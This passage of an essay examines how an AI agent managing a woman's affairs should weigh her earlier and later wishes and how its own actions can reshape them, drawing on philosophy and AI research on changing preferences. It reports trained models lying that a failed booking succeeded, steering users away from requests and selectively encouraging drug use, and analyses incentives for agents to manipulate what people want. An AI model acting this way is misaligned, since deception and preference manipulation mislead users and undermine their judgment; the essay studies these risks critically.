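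3. Ask for the reasons behind her present answer. If she now wants a nursing home, her reason shows whether her income, her free time or her sense of duty has changed. The agent should not ask her to justify the old entry, because Strandberg and colleagues found the largest shifts among people who had defended a false answer. Their experiments don't show whether giving reasons for a freely stated answer also strengthens it.

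4. Show what each answer would lead to. The agent compares home care, a nursing home and any other realistic option on the same points: monthly cost, help at night, distance from Ana and how hard the choice is to reverse. It then asks whether her answer is still the same, and keeps both versions. The CoShop results support complete descriptions. They don't show that a comparison written by the agent would be neutral, so Ana's brother or a care adviser should check what it leaves out.

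5. Wait before a large change, then ask again. If Ana wants to move her father, the ten-day wait she set on the first day applies. In the Swedish experiments, the shifts shrank within a week but did not disappear: 41% to 47% of the answers people had accepted were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original view. Waiting alone is therefore not enough. After ten days the agent should repeat the open question without reminding her of her last answer. Nobody has tested whether this leads to decisions people regret less. If her two answers differ, the agent keeps the current carers and shows her both.

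## Whether to follow the earlier or the later preferences when they conflict

Ana may think carefully about a well-asked question and still give an answer that contradicts what she wanted seven years earlier. The agent then knows both wishes but can act on only one. The usual approach to making AI systems do what people want defines a person's values by her preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists changes in those preferences among the difficulties with this approach.

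*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a woman named Alice. Because of health problems, she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant must either overrule her or drop her earlier instruction in exactly the situation she gave it for.

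In a second version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. By the end she approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified at the start.

### A model of changing preferences

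Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps and collects a score for each step under one fixed scoring rule. In a DR-MDP, the scoring rule depends on the person's state of mind, which can change along the way. The model has five parts:

- *S*: the possible states of the world, such as whether Ana's father lives at home
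- Θ: the possible states of mind of the person, each written θ
- *A*: the actions open to the agent
- *T*: the probability of each next state of the world and of the person's mind, given the present ones and the agent's action
- *R*(θ, *s*, *a*, *s*′): the score that the person in state of mind θ gives to a step in which action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′

A state of mind includes everything that affects the person's judgment, so it covers moods and beliefs as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that current methods can cleanly separate the two.

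A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. A policy is best by θ if it earns the highest expected total when θ scores every step, including steps when the person is in some other state of mind. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every θ the person could come to have. At both 46 and 53, Ana wants her bills paid on time, so the same policy for the bills is best by her preferences at either age. But no policy for her father's care is best both by her preferences when she rules out nursing homes and by her preferences when she wants to choose one.

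A single scoring rule that treats Ana's state of mind as one more fact about the world doesn't resolve the conflict. Someone still has to decide how the rule should score a year in a nursing home that Ana at 46 would have hated and Ana at 53 prefers.

### Four ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an agent could have in such cases. Four differ only in which of the person's states of mind they use to score each step. The other four limit the agent's influence or how far ahead it looks, and later sections cover those limits. Here the delegation has *n* steps, the person's state of mind starts as θ₀ and ends as θₙ, and Σ sums the scores of all the steps.

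| Objective | What the agent maximizes | Motive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary | Σ *R*(θₜ, step *t*) | The person living through a moment should be the one to judge it | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
| Initial | Σ *R*(θ₀, step *t*) | An agent that ignores later changes should have no reason to cause them | It holds her to views she has given up |
| Final | Σ *R*(θₙ, step *t*) | People judge best in hindsight | Her objections along the way count for nothing |
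| Privileged | Σ *R*(θ∗, step *t*) | One state of mind, θ∗, is the right judge | Someone has to pick it |

Developers may have chosen one of these objectives unintentionally. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under simplifying assumptions, training a recommender system on clicks resembles optimizing the momentary objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They argue that training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers resembles optimizing the final objective, because people rate an answer after it could have influenced them.

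In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he returns to his original state of mind or stays in it. He scores each step as follows:

| Bob's state of mind | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | +100 |

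Over ten steps, the objectives lead to these totals:

| Objective | Do nothing every time | Show the content every time | The system's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary | 100 | 800 | Show it |
| Initial | 100 | −1,000 | Do nothing |
| Final | 100 | 1,000 | Show it |
| Privileged, with the original Bob as judge | 100 | −1,000 | Do nothing |
| Privileged, with the converted Bob as judge | −1,000 | 1,000 | Show it |

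Under the momentary objective, Bob objects once, which scores −100, and then enjoys the content nine times. The system's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Over two steps it would leave him alone, because that scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Under the final objective, it converts him even if there is only one step, because that objective scores the conversion by the preferences Bob has afterward.

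The initial objective protects Bob here only because he doesn't start as a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one when the system learns his preferences, the system will show him conspiracy content forever, and if he loses interest it will try to draw him back. Relearning his preferences every year may not help, because after a year of conspiracy content Bob will probably ask for more.

Most readers will think that the original Bob should be the judge. But Carroll and colleagues give the same four numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want until she has started, or leave her where she is. Many people would side with the energized Diana, who corresponds to the converted Bob. A formula that sees only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't side with the original Bob and the energized Diana.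 (Someone who thinks the trainer should leave tired people alone will see no conflict.)

The initial objective also fails because it can lead an agent to turn a person into someone who regrets the change, even though it was meant to remove any reason to change him. In the paper's "writer's curse", adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life, scoring it −10 per step. An agent with the initial objective pushes him into poetry and keeps him there because it judges the outcome by his original ambition.

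With the momentary objective, the agent leaves Derek alone. With the final objective, the agent keeps him writing until the last step and then stops influencing him, apparently because his ambition returns and he then approves of all the poetry. With the privileged objective, the answer again depends on which preferences are used to judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable to push him into poetry but note that readers may disagree. Derek did say he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so one could argue that he got what he asked for.

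### Adding up scores from different states of mind

A defender of the momentary objective could say that Bob should become a conspiracy theorist if the numbers are right, because he gains more than he loses. The defender could add that if conversion were so bad, the original Bob would have scored it below −100.

Over ten steps, the original Bob needs a score below −800 to make the system leave him alone, so suppose he says −900. The converted Bob can then raise his own score for the content from 100 to 200, which brings the total for conversion to −900 + 9 × 200, or 900, against 100 for doing nothing. The original Bob can answer with −2,000, and the two can keep escalating without limit. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the objective works only if both states of mind use the same scale, and nothing in the scores guarantees that they do.

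They also construct a case in which the momentary objective leads an agent to influence a person who, in every state of mind he can have, would prefer that it do nothing. After the agent influences him, he gives a score of 25 to each step in which it does nothing and 20 to each step in which it influences him. Before, he also prefers that it do nothing, but all his scores are lower. The agent influences him because his scores are higher afterwards. If Ana became more cheerful about everything once her father had moved, an agent with this objective could count her cheerfulness as a reason for the move.

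The privileged objective requires a judge instead of comparisons of this kind. Some philosophers have proposed an ideal observer, who knows all the relevant facts, imagines them vividly and considers them calmly and impartially. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed following what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. An agent can't consult such a person, so it could at most ask Ana when she is rested and has seen the facts, and accept that this is a rough substitute.

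None of the eight objectives gives acceptable results in every example. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people with no theory of which wishes count manage to help friends whose wishes change.

### Whether a lost desire still counts

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit uses the example of a young poet to ask whether a desire still gives someone a reason to act after he has lost it. Many desires apply only while they last. Ana wants fish on Friday only if she still feels like fish then, so if she loses the desire, there is nothing left to satisfy. But the poet wants to write poetry all his life, whatever he comes to feel later. If he loses that desire, it seems odd to say that he still has a reason to write poems he no longer cares about.

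Few people believe that a person's past desires should count as much as her future ones. This is a problem for the view that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of her life. If time makes no difference, she should save for desires she doesn't have yet, but she should also give her past desires as much weight as her future ones.

One objection is that people honor desires that nobody has any more, for example when they carry out a dead woman's will. Someone who agrees with Parfit can reply that the woman died without changing her mind, whereas the former poet changed his. Similarly, if Ana once promised her father that he could stay at home, she still has a reason to keep the promise after her conviction has gone, but that reason comes from him, and he can release her from it.

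The agent can also use Parfit's distinction on the first day, by asking Ana whether "Keep Dad in his own home" means "as long as I believe in it" or "even if I stop believing in it". She probably hasn't thought about which she means. The agent should record her answer.

### Judging each life from the inside

In "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers choices that will change the chooser's preferences. Someone may know that she will wish she were single if she marries, and wish she were married if she stays single. Bykvist starts from the idea that a person's preferences matter because they affect how well her life goes for her. How she would have felt about a life she never leads doesn't affect how well her life goes. She should therefore rate each possible life by the preferences she would have while living it, and choose the one she rates highest.

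Suppose Ana would rate her life at 6 out of 10 if her father stayed at home, and at 7 if he moved and she got used to it. Bykvist's rule favors the move, even though, if he stayed at home, she would rate the life in which he moved at 2.

This rule has the same problem in Bob's case as the momentary objective. The converted Bob rates his life at 100 per step, and the unconverted Bob rates his at 10. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the approach assumes that people can trust the judgment of their future selves, which is doubtful if someone has manipulated them. A defender could count only preferences formed in an acceptable way. That would exclude Bob's conversion, but it requires a separate account of which changes are acceptable, which Bykvist's rule doesn't supply.

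### Weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), lets all of a person's selves count. Each self has its own scores for the options, and the person chooses by a weighted average:

value of an option = Σ (weight of a self × that self's score for the option)

Here is how this could work for Ana at 53, with invented scores out of 10:

| Self | Weight | Home care | Nursing home |
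|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at 46 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Ana at 53 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Ana at 58 | 0.3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 5.5 | 6.1 |

These weights favor the nursing home. If Ana gave her 46-year-old self a weight above about 25% and kept the ratio between the other two weights the same, the result would favor home care. The decision can therefore depend on a number nobody has measured.

Carroll and colleagues consider the framework a significant step forward, but they raise two problems with the weights. First, if Ana resets them before every decision, her plans may contradict each other. In year six she gives her earlier self a weight of 30% and signs a two-year contract for home care. In year seven she lowers that weight to 20% and wants to break the contract. Second, the scores may already reflect the weights. When Bob gives his own conversion a score of −100, he has presumably taken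 into account how little he cares about becoming a happy conspiracy theorist, so a low weight on the converted Bob would count this twice.

Pettigrew's defenders can reply that every other rule also sets weights, but implicitly. An agent that always obeys the latest message gives the present self a weight of 100%, and one that never updates the record gives it 0%. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only Pettigrew's approach has this problem, but it doesn't tell an agent which weights to use. An agent that chose them itself would be making Ana's decision for her.

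### Experiences nobody can judge beforehand

Bykvist's and Pettigrew's approaches both require Ana to predict how she will feel. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices she can't. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Someone who has never had such an experience doesn't know what it would be like, so she can't assign it a value. Even if she correctly predicted how her present self would react, she wouldn't know how she will feel once her preferences have changed. Paul suggests that she decide instead whether she wants to discover that new life.

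Paul argues that other people's reports of an experience may not show how Ana would judge it. Her agent could find a hundred families who moved a parent into a nursing home and report how many were glad they did. That would show how things usually turn out, but Ana may not be like most of those families. The move may also have changed what the families care about. If it made them care less about keeping parents at home, most of them will say afterwards that they chose well, as the converted Bob would.

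The objection still applies in part to Ana, because her case is less extreme than Paul's. Her father could stay in a nursing home for two weeks of respite care while the agent keeps his carers available. She would learn something about how the arrangement suits them both, and could still change her mind. Two weeks can't show her how she'll feel after a year, but an agent should look for a trial like this before it tries to calculate which life she would prefer.

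### Earlier wishes in dementia

Philosophers and lawyers have argued most about earlier and later wishes in cases of dementia, where the later person can't review the earlier decision. Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy with her simple days. Dworkin asks what her doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed while she had dementia.

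Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. *Critical interests* are in what makes a life good as a whole, such as raising children well or dying in keeping with one's convictions. Margo still has experiential interests, but he thinks she can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, so she hasn't replaced her earlier decision with a new one. He concludes that respect for her autonomy and for her critical interests both favor following the document, even though she is enjoying her life.

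Rebecca Dresser objects in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that people who sign advance directives know little about what dementia will be like for them and may expect more misery than they will feel. She adds that many people don't think of their lives as stories that need a fitting end. Dresser would give the patient's current interests priority over values the patient can no longer remember. She also raises the possibility, drawn from Parfit's work on personal identity, that the patient and the signer are too weakly connected for the signer to decide for the patient.

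The main objection to Dworkin's view is that it would let a contented woman die of a treatable illness. He answers that people care about more than how they feel from day to day, and that ignoring their considered decisions once they are ill takes away their control over something they may dread. The main objection to Dresser's view is that it would make advance directives useless in the cases people write them for. Someone who shares her view can answer that the directives would still guide doctors when the patient's present interests are unclear, and that this is better than a rule that can harm the patient it is meant to protect.

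Dworkin and Dresser agree about Ana at 53. She can still make decisions, so for Dworkin her new view of what children owe their parents replaces the old one, and Dresser puts her present interests first anyway. They would disagree if she developed dementia at 54 and became upset whenever anyone mentioned her father's nursing home, insisting as she did at 46 that he belongs at home. Dworkin would follow the decision she made at 53, while she could still reflect on it. Dresser would give more weight to her distress, and might favor moving him back, or at least not mentioning the nursing home in front of her. Following her latest wish and following her earliest would then lead to the same choice, so neither rule would describe the disagreement.

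### Preferences about how preferences change

A proposal associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano is to serve a person's current preferences, including her *meta-preferences*, or preferences about preferences, such as how they should change. Ana may want her view of nursing homes to change if she learns more about them, but not because she is tired. An agent that serves both wishes doesn't hold her to her old view, as an agent following the initial objective would, and it has no justification for changing her preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

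The proposal could also explain why Bob and Diana seem to call for different treatment. In the model of Carroll and colleagues, people score what the agent does but can't explicitly score a change from one state of mind to another. The paper suggests letting them do so. Suppose the original Bob gives −150 to becoming a conspiracy theorist, and the tired Diana gives +150 to becoming someone who exercises. By their present preferences, showing Bob the content would then score −100 − 150, or −250, and nudging Diana would score −100 + 150, or +50. Doing nothing scores +10 for both, so the agent leaves Bob alone and nudges Diana.

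This works only if people have such preferences, and *Humans are not agents* argues that they are often unformed. It imagines someone who doesn't want to live past a hundred but who will, every year, want to live one more year. Whoever arranges his diary has to choose which of two philosophers he meets first. One would persuade him to follow his long-term preferences and the other his short-term ones, and whichever he meets first will convince him permanently. The scheduler can't follow his meta-preference, because the meeting creates it. Ana's agent would be in the same position if it had to choose whether she first spoke to a priest or to a nursing home's sales office.

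Her present preferences can also be mistaken. If there is a right answer about what children owe their parents, Ana may be wrong about it, and also about how to find it. An agent that follows her preferences about change would then help her act on those mistakes. The agent could also mislead her with a persuasive argument, even if it was trying to help. A defender of following her preferences can reply that the alternative is an agent that acts on its own opinion of what she ought to value. That opinion could be just as mistaken, and she would find it much harder to correct.

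Ana's meta-preferences about which factors should influence her decisions are narrower and may be easier to find. *Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests that when someone's choices are inconsistent over time, the passage of time may be a factor in those choices that the person doesn't endorse. The agent can ask Ana which factors she endorses without asking for a theory of her own development. She would probably say that the hour of the night shouldn't determine where her father lives, and she might well say that months of talks with her brother should.

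### Ana's reversal

When Ana writes "find him a home" late at night in year three and regrets it by morning, nearly all these positions favor waiting. An agent following the initial objective would keep her father at home, and so would one following the momentary objective, since her regret would last much longer than her mood. The final objective could still allow the move if she would eventually approve of it. An agent that obeyed only her preferences at that moment would move him, but under the version of this approach associated with Christiano, it would wait if she had said she doesn't want to decide such things at night.

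In year seven she asks for the same thing after months of thought, and there is more disagreement:

| Position | What it implies in year seven | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary objective | Move him | The agent might score higher by reviving her old conviction |
| Initial objective | Keep him at home | Nothing she says later |
| Final objective | Whichever arrangement she will end up approving of | How the agent influences her |
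| Privileged objective | Move him, if the judge is Ana as she is now, calm and informed | A different judge |
| Parfit | Move him | A promise to her father |
| Bykvist | Whichever life she would rate higher from the inside | Better forecasts of how she will feel |
| Pettigrew | Move him, with the weights used above | More weight on her earlier self |
| Paul | Forecasts of how it will feel cannot settle it | Whether she wants to find out |
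| Dworkin and Dresser | Move him | Ana losing the ability to decide |
| Current preferences, including those about change | Move him, if she endorses the way she changed her mind | Learning that something she rejects caused the change |

Of these positions, only following the initial objective rules out the move whatever Ana says, and few people would want an agent that works this way for ten years. A reasonable default is for the agent to follow her present preference once she has thought it over, and to treat the earlier one as a reason to check and to wait. This also fits her legal position, since she can generally revoke her instructions while she has capacity. This default doesn't settle how much her father's own wishes should count, because all these positions are about how to weigh Ana's preferences against one another.

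The default works less well for Alice. She foresaw that she would ask for fast food, so the request is poor evidence that she has changed her mind. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she has given up her plan. If she has, she will certainly ask for fast food this month, but if she hasn't, there is still an 80% chance that she will ask because she is tempted. Her request then raises the chance that she has given up the plan from 10% to only 12%. Suppose instead that she cancels the plan on a quiet morning after a good medical report, which she would certainly do if she had given it up but would do only 5% of the time if she still wanted it. The chance then rises to 69%. The assistant should be more willing to accept the cancellation than the late-night order, even though both came after her first instruction.

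But even if the assistant is almost certain that Alice still wants to eat well, it may have to choose between her plan and her freedom to break it. Some people would want it to refuse, and others would be furious if it did. Refusing to order a burger matters little, because Alice can order one herself. Ana may have no practical way around an agent that controls the payments and contracts for her father's care. She can agree in advance to a short delay, as she did with the ten-day wait, without giving the agent a veto over everything she later comes to believe.

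If Ana would be equally content a year after moving or a year after deciding not to, the agent can't use her later approval to choose between them. It should show her both options and let her decide. If it picked the one easier to manage, she would probably thank it a year later, but that wouldn't be evidence that it had chosen well.

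## How the agent's own actions change what the principal wants

If Ana approves of her father's nursing home a year after he moves in, her agent may be part of the reason. During that year it chose which problems to tell her about, drafted her messages to the staff and picked the articles she read on dementia care. An agent that tries to follow her considered wishes can therefore end up following wishes it helped shape.

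### Influence compared with inaction

Carroll and colleagues measure an agent's *influence* against an *inaction baseline*, the course a person's preferences would have taken if the agent had done nothing. Nobody can predict that course exactly, so they assign a probability to each possible course. An agent influences someone if its way of acting changes those probabilities.

Suppose Ana has a 30% chance of dropping her conviction about home care by age 53 without the agent, and a 50% chance with the agent. Among 1,000 principals like her, about 500 would drop the conviction instead of 300. If the agent never prevents anyone from dropping it, the agent caused about 200 of those 500 changes. If Ana drops hers, nobody can tell from her own history whether the agent caused the change.

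Influence in this sense can be welcome. If the agent tells Ana about respite care and this makes her more open to nursing homes, she may be glad of the influence. The agent can also influence her by helping her keep a preference she might otherwise have lost. If the carers it arranges spare her the exhausting evenings that would have weakened her conviction, she may still hold the same preference at 53 because of the agent, and her preference record will show no change.

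It matters whether the agent gains from the change. A rough test is whether it would have acted the same way if its actions had no effect on what the principal wants. In Bob's case, the scoring rewarded influence. Conspiracy content scored −100 until it converted him, so a system that couldn't convert him would not have shown it to him. But an agent that always books the cheapest airline would do so whether or not Ana grew fond of that airline, so her fondness is a side effect.

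Carroll and colleagues define an incentive to influence more broadly. They say one exists whenever every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, even if the change is only a side effect of doing the job in the best way.

### When changing the principal's mind pays

Suppose developers train the agent to maximize Ana's monthly satisfaction ratings. Her father's home care involves many phone calls, and she rates each month 5 out of 10. If the agent spent six months praising nursing homes, she would find this tiresome and rate those months 3. She would then agree to move her father into one and rate each month 7. She might stay content, or she might regret the move after two years and rate every later month 2.

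The best choice depends on the agent's *horizon*, the length of time over which it adds up her ratings:

| Horizon | Leave her alone | Campaign, and she stays content | Campaign, and she regrets it after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 months | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 24 months | 120 | 144 | 144 |
| 60 months | 300 | 396 | 216 |

Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects of the horizon, and this example has all of them:

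- A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. An agent trained to plan three months ahead cannot learn a plan that takes six.
- It can make influence worthwhile. The campaign costs 12 points in its first six months and gains 2 points a month afterwards, so it pays only if the agent looks more than 12 months ahead.
- It can reveal later costs. If Ana will regret the move, the campaign still looks good over two years, but over five years it is clearly worse than leaving her alone.

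Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about the second effect for a person who can have either of two sets of preferences. A particular action always switches her from the original set to the other, and nothing switches her back. The agent follows the momentary objective. If the agent can earn a higher long-run average score after the switch than is possible without it, every best plan includes the switch once the horizon is long enough.

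The points the agent loses by changing Ana's mind don't affect this conclusion, because a one-time loss averages out to almost nothing over a long enough period. The size of the loss does affect how long that period must be. If the campaign lost the agent 1,200 points instead of 12, the agent would need 50 years to recover them at 2 points a month, so an agent with a ten-year delegation would leave Ana alone. The theorem also doesn't cover people who can change back, as Ana probably could.

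### Why planning one step ahead is no cure

If an agent with a long horizon can gain from a campaign to change what the person wants, developers could instead build an agent that doesn't plan at all. Under the *myopic objective*, the agent chooses each action only for the score it earns at that step, judged by the person's preferences at that moment. It would never spend six months on a campaign, because it would lose points on the first day.

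Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show what can still go wrong. Suppose a reader who trusts a news app scores a good article at 5 and a clickbait article at 8. One clickbait article destroys her trust, and from then on she scores good articles at 2 and clickbait at 3. A myopic app, which maximizes only the next score, shows her clickbait at every step, because 8 is more than 5 and 3 is more than 2. Over ten steps it earns 35 points, while an app that showed only good articles would earn 50. The best plan shows nine good articles and puts one clickbait article last, when no later score depends on her trust. YouTube explored optimizing over longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

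The myopic app gains nothing from the reader's loss of trust, and would show her clickbait even if her trust survived. It has no reason either to change her or to avoid changing her. Ana's agent could erode her trust in the same way with messages headed "Last seat at this price!", which get quick approval. By year four she might ignore everything it sends, including a message that her father has fallen.

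Even a one-step agent can gain by influencing people if its score depends on what they think afterwards, as Bob's conversion under the final objective showed.

Myopic agents are also less capable. One that looked only at today's score would have no reason to build up Ana's reserve of three months' expenses. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. If a developer retrains a one-step agent every month and keeps whichever version has lost the fewest customers over the past year, that selection could favor versions that slowly influence what customers want, even though no version planned to.

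### What models learn from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a language model directly on its users' approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs up or down. Each conversation lasted one or two turns.

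In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors. After training, the model often lied that the booking had succeeded, or tried to change what the user wanted by talking her out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers removed from the training data any conversations that another model judged harmful, the model stopped lying and learned to discourage the trip instead.

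In another setting, users told the model about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some rewarded the model for encouraging them, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving everyone else sound advice. It did this even when the researchers didn't tell it that these users were gullible. The trained model scored no worse than the original on public tests of flattery and toxic language. A travel agent's developer who checked only customers' average experience could similarly miss a problem that affected Ana and few others.

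Williams and colleagues repeated the training with larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters, and again saw much more harmful behavior. But they simulated the users and designed the settings so that harmful answers could earn approval. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes the problem worse.

Real users also sometimes approve of answers that could undermine their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, take over her moral judgments or take over decisions that depend on her values.

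Training may not pass on to the model users' preference for answers that take over their judgment. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people like, then use it to score the language model's answers. Sharma and colleagues took 360 invented prompts that invited answers of this kind, generated 32 answers to each, and had a standard preference model choose the best. Raw user approval would have rewarded answers that took over the user's judgment, but the preference model's choices were about as likely to do so as the answers overall.

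### Side effects of doing the job

An agent with no incentive to change Ana's preferences can still change them through its ordinary work. Suppose it shows her three care agencies because those three publish their prices online. A charity runs a day center two streets from her father's house, but it has no website, so she never hears of it. After six years she sees only two options for him, carers at home or a nursing home. Without the agent she might have asked a neighbor, who would have mentioned the day center. She sincerely prefers a nursing home, but she formed that preference from a list the agent had shortened.

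Repetition can turn a convenient choice into a habit. The agent books one airline for four years because its fares are lowest. Ana learns her way around its airports and collects its points, and in year five she would pay $30 more to stay with it. Stigler and Becker would say that her tastes are the same, but practice has made this airline's flights worth more to her. Whether or not her tastes have changed, she would choose differently if the agent had spread its bookings across several airlines. The habit also affects the trips she books herself, and if she chooses the same airline for work, the agent may record this as her own preference and book the airline even more often.

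Ana may also lose skills she no longer uses. Sharma and colleagues argue that this doesn't always matter. Someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no worse at seeing the world accurately or acting on her values. The same is true if Ana forgets how to search for fares. But suppose the agent now speaks to the carers for her, and she no longer notices whether her father is eating or sleeping well. She needs that knowledge to judge whether he should stay at home. As it fades, she will depend more on the agent's summaries, and she may come to prefer leaving the decision to the agent because she no longer feels able to make it.

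The agent can also reshape Ana's life by doing its work well. Because it handles her father's appointments, she has free evenings at 48 and accepts a promotion with longer hours. By 51 her time is scarce, and she values an hour at $40 instead of $10. She starts refusing connecting flights, and the agent correctly detects a change in her priorities that it helped cause. Few people would object to this influence. But the new job also makes home care harder to keep up, which may be part of why she comes to doubt that children owe it to their parents. Sharma and colleagues warn that such effects can compound, since a person who acts on distorted beliefs or on values that aren't hers ends up in circumstances that reflect them.

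Support for these routes comes mainly from reasoning and from comparisons with other settings, such as the employees who stayed in an old health plan that few new employees chose. To measure how personal agents change preferences in these ways, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without an agent for years.

### What advice does to opinions and acts

The evidence on advice is much better. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant the researchers had set up to favor one side. The assistant's side affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. An agent that drafts Ana's letters to her brother could affect her in the same way. If a draft begins, "We both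 know Dad is happiest at home," she may send the sentence because it reads well and believe it a little more afterwards.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral subject. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

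The models seem to have won by making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' speed and message length, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. Ana would normally get the same kind of long, fast, fact-filled summary if she asked her agent about nursing homes.

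In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from those three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. They had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a much longer period than earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion, which lasted one and two months.

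A single conversation with the agent would therefore probably have little effect on Ana's opinions a year later, but the agent talks to her every week. About 15% of the AI's effect remained, and if it faded at a steady rate over ten months, about 83% would remain from one month to the next. At that rate, an agent that moved her opinion by 1 point a month would eventually keep it about 5 points away from where it would otherwise be. This calculation assumes that repeated small effects add up. The experiments didn't test that, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it among the questions for future research.

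The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and found no detectable effect of either. But if the agent's summary persuades Ana to sign a two-year contract this week, the contract will still bind her after her enthusiasm has faded.

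The researchers had told these models to persuade. An agent that only answers Ana's questions would probably influence her less in each conversation, although she may trust it more than participants trusted a stranger.

To see how often people hand over their judgment in ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues also had language models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations involved users who systematically left moral judgments to Claude, and the same range applied to users who handed over decisions in many parts of their lives. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and 5% of those about health, had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgments or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Decisions about a father's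 care fall mostly in the riskier areas.

Some users asked what to say to a partner or relative, sent Claude's wording unchanged and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had taken a distorted action appeared in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an undercount, because someone who regrets a message may never return to that conversation to say so. The study also couldn't track users across conversations, so it can't show whether people who keep asking Claude for moral verdicts end up with different values.

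| Study | What it measured | When | Bearing on lasting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | How trained models treat simulated users | During short conversations | None directly, since no real users took part |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinions on social media | Right after writing | Shows a change of opinion, but not whether it lasts |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of risk and regret in real use | Within single conversations | Shows opportunities for influence, not later preferences |
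| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Agreement with a proposal | Right after, and 5 to 10 months later | Shows a small lasting change in opinion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity | A donation of up to £1 | Right after, and about 4.5 months later | Shows the effect on single acts |

None of these studies measured a lasting preference about a person's own life, such as where her father should live.

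### Why asking again cannot reveal influence

A yearly review with neutral questions can show what Ana wants now, but not how she came to want it. In the earlier example, the agent caused 200 of every 500 changes of mind, so if Ana has dropped her conviction, there is a 40% chance that the agent is responsible. If the agent asks, she will almost certainly say she stands by her new view, whether she reached it through long talks with her brother or because the agent praised nursing homes for six months. Since her answer is equally likely in both cases, the chance stays at 40% no matter how many times the agent asks.

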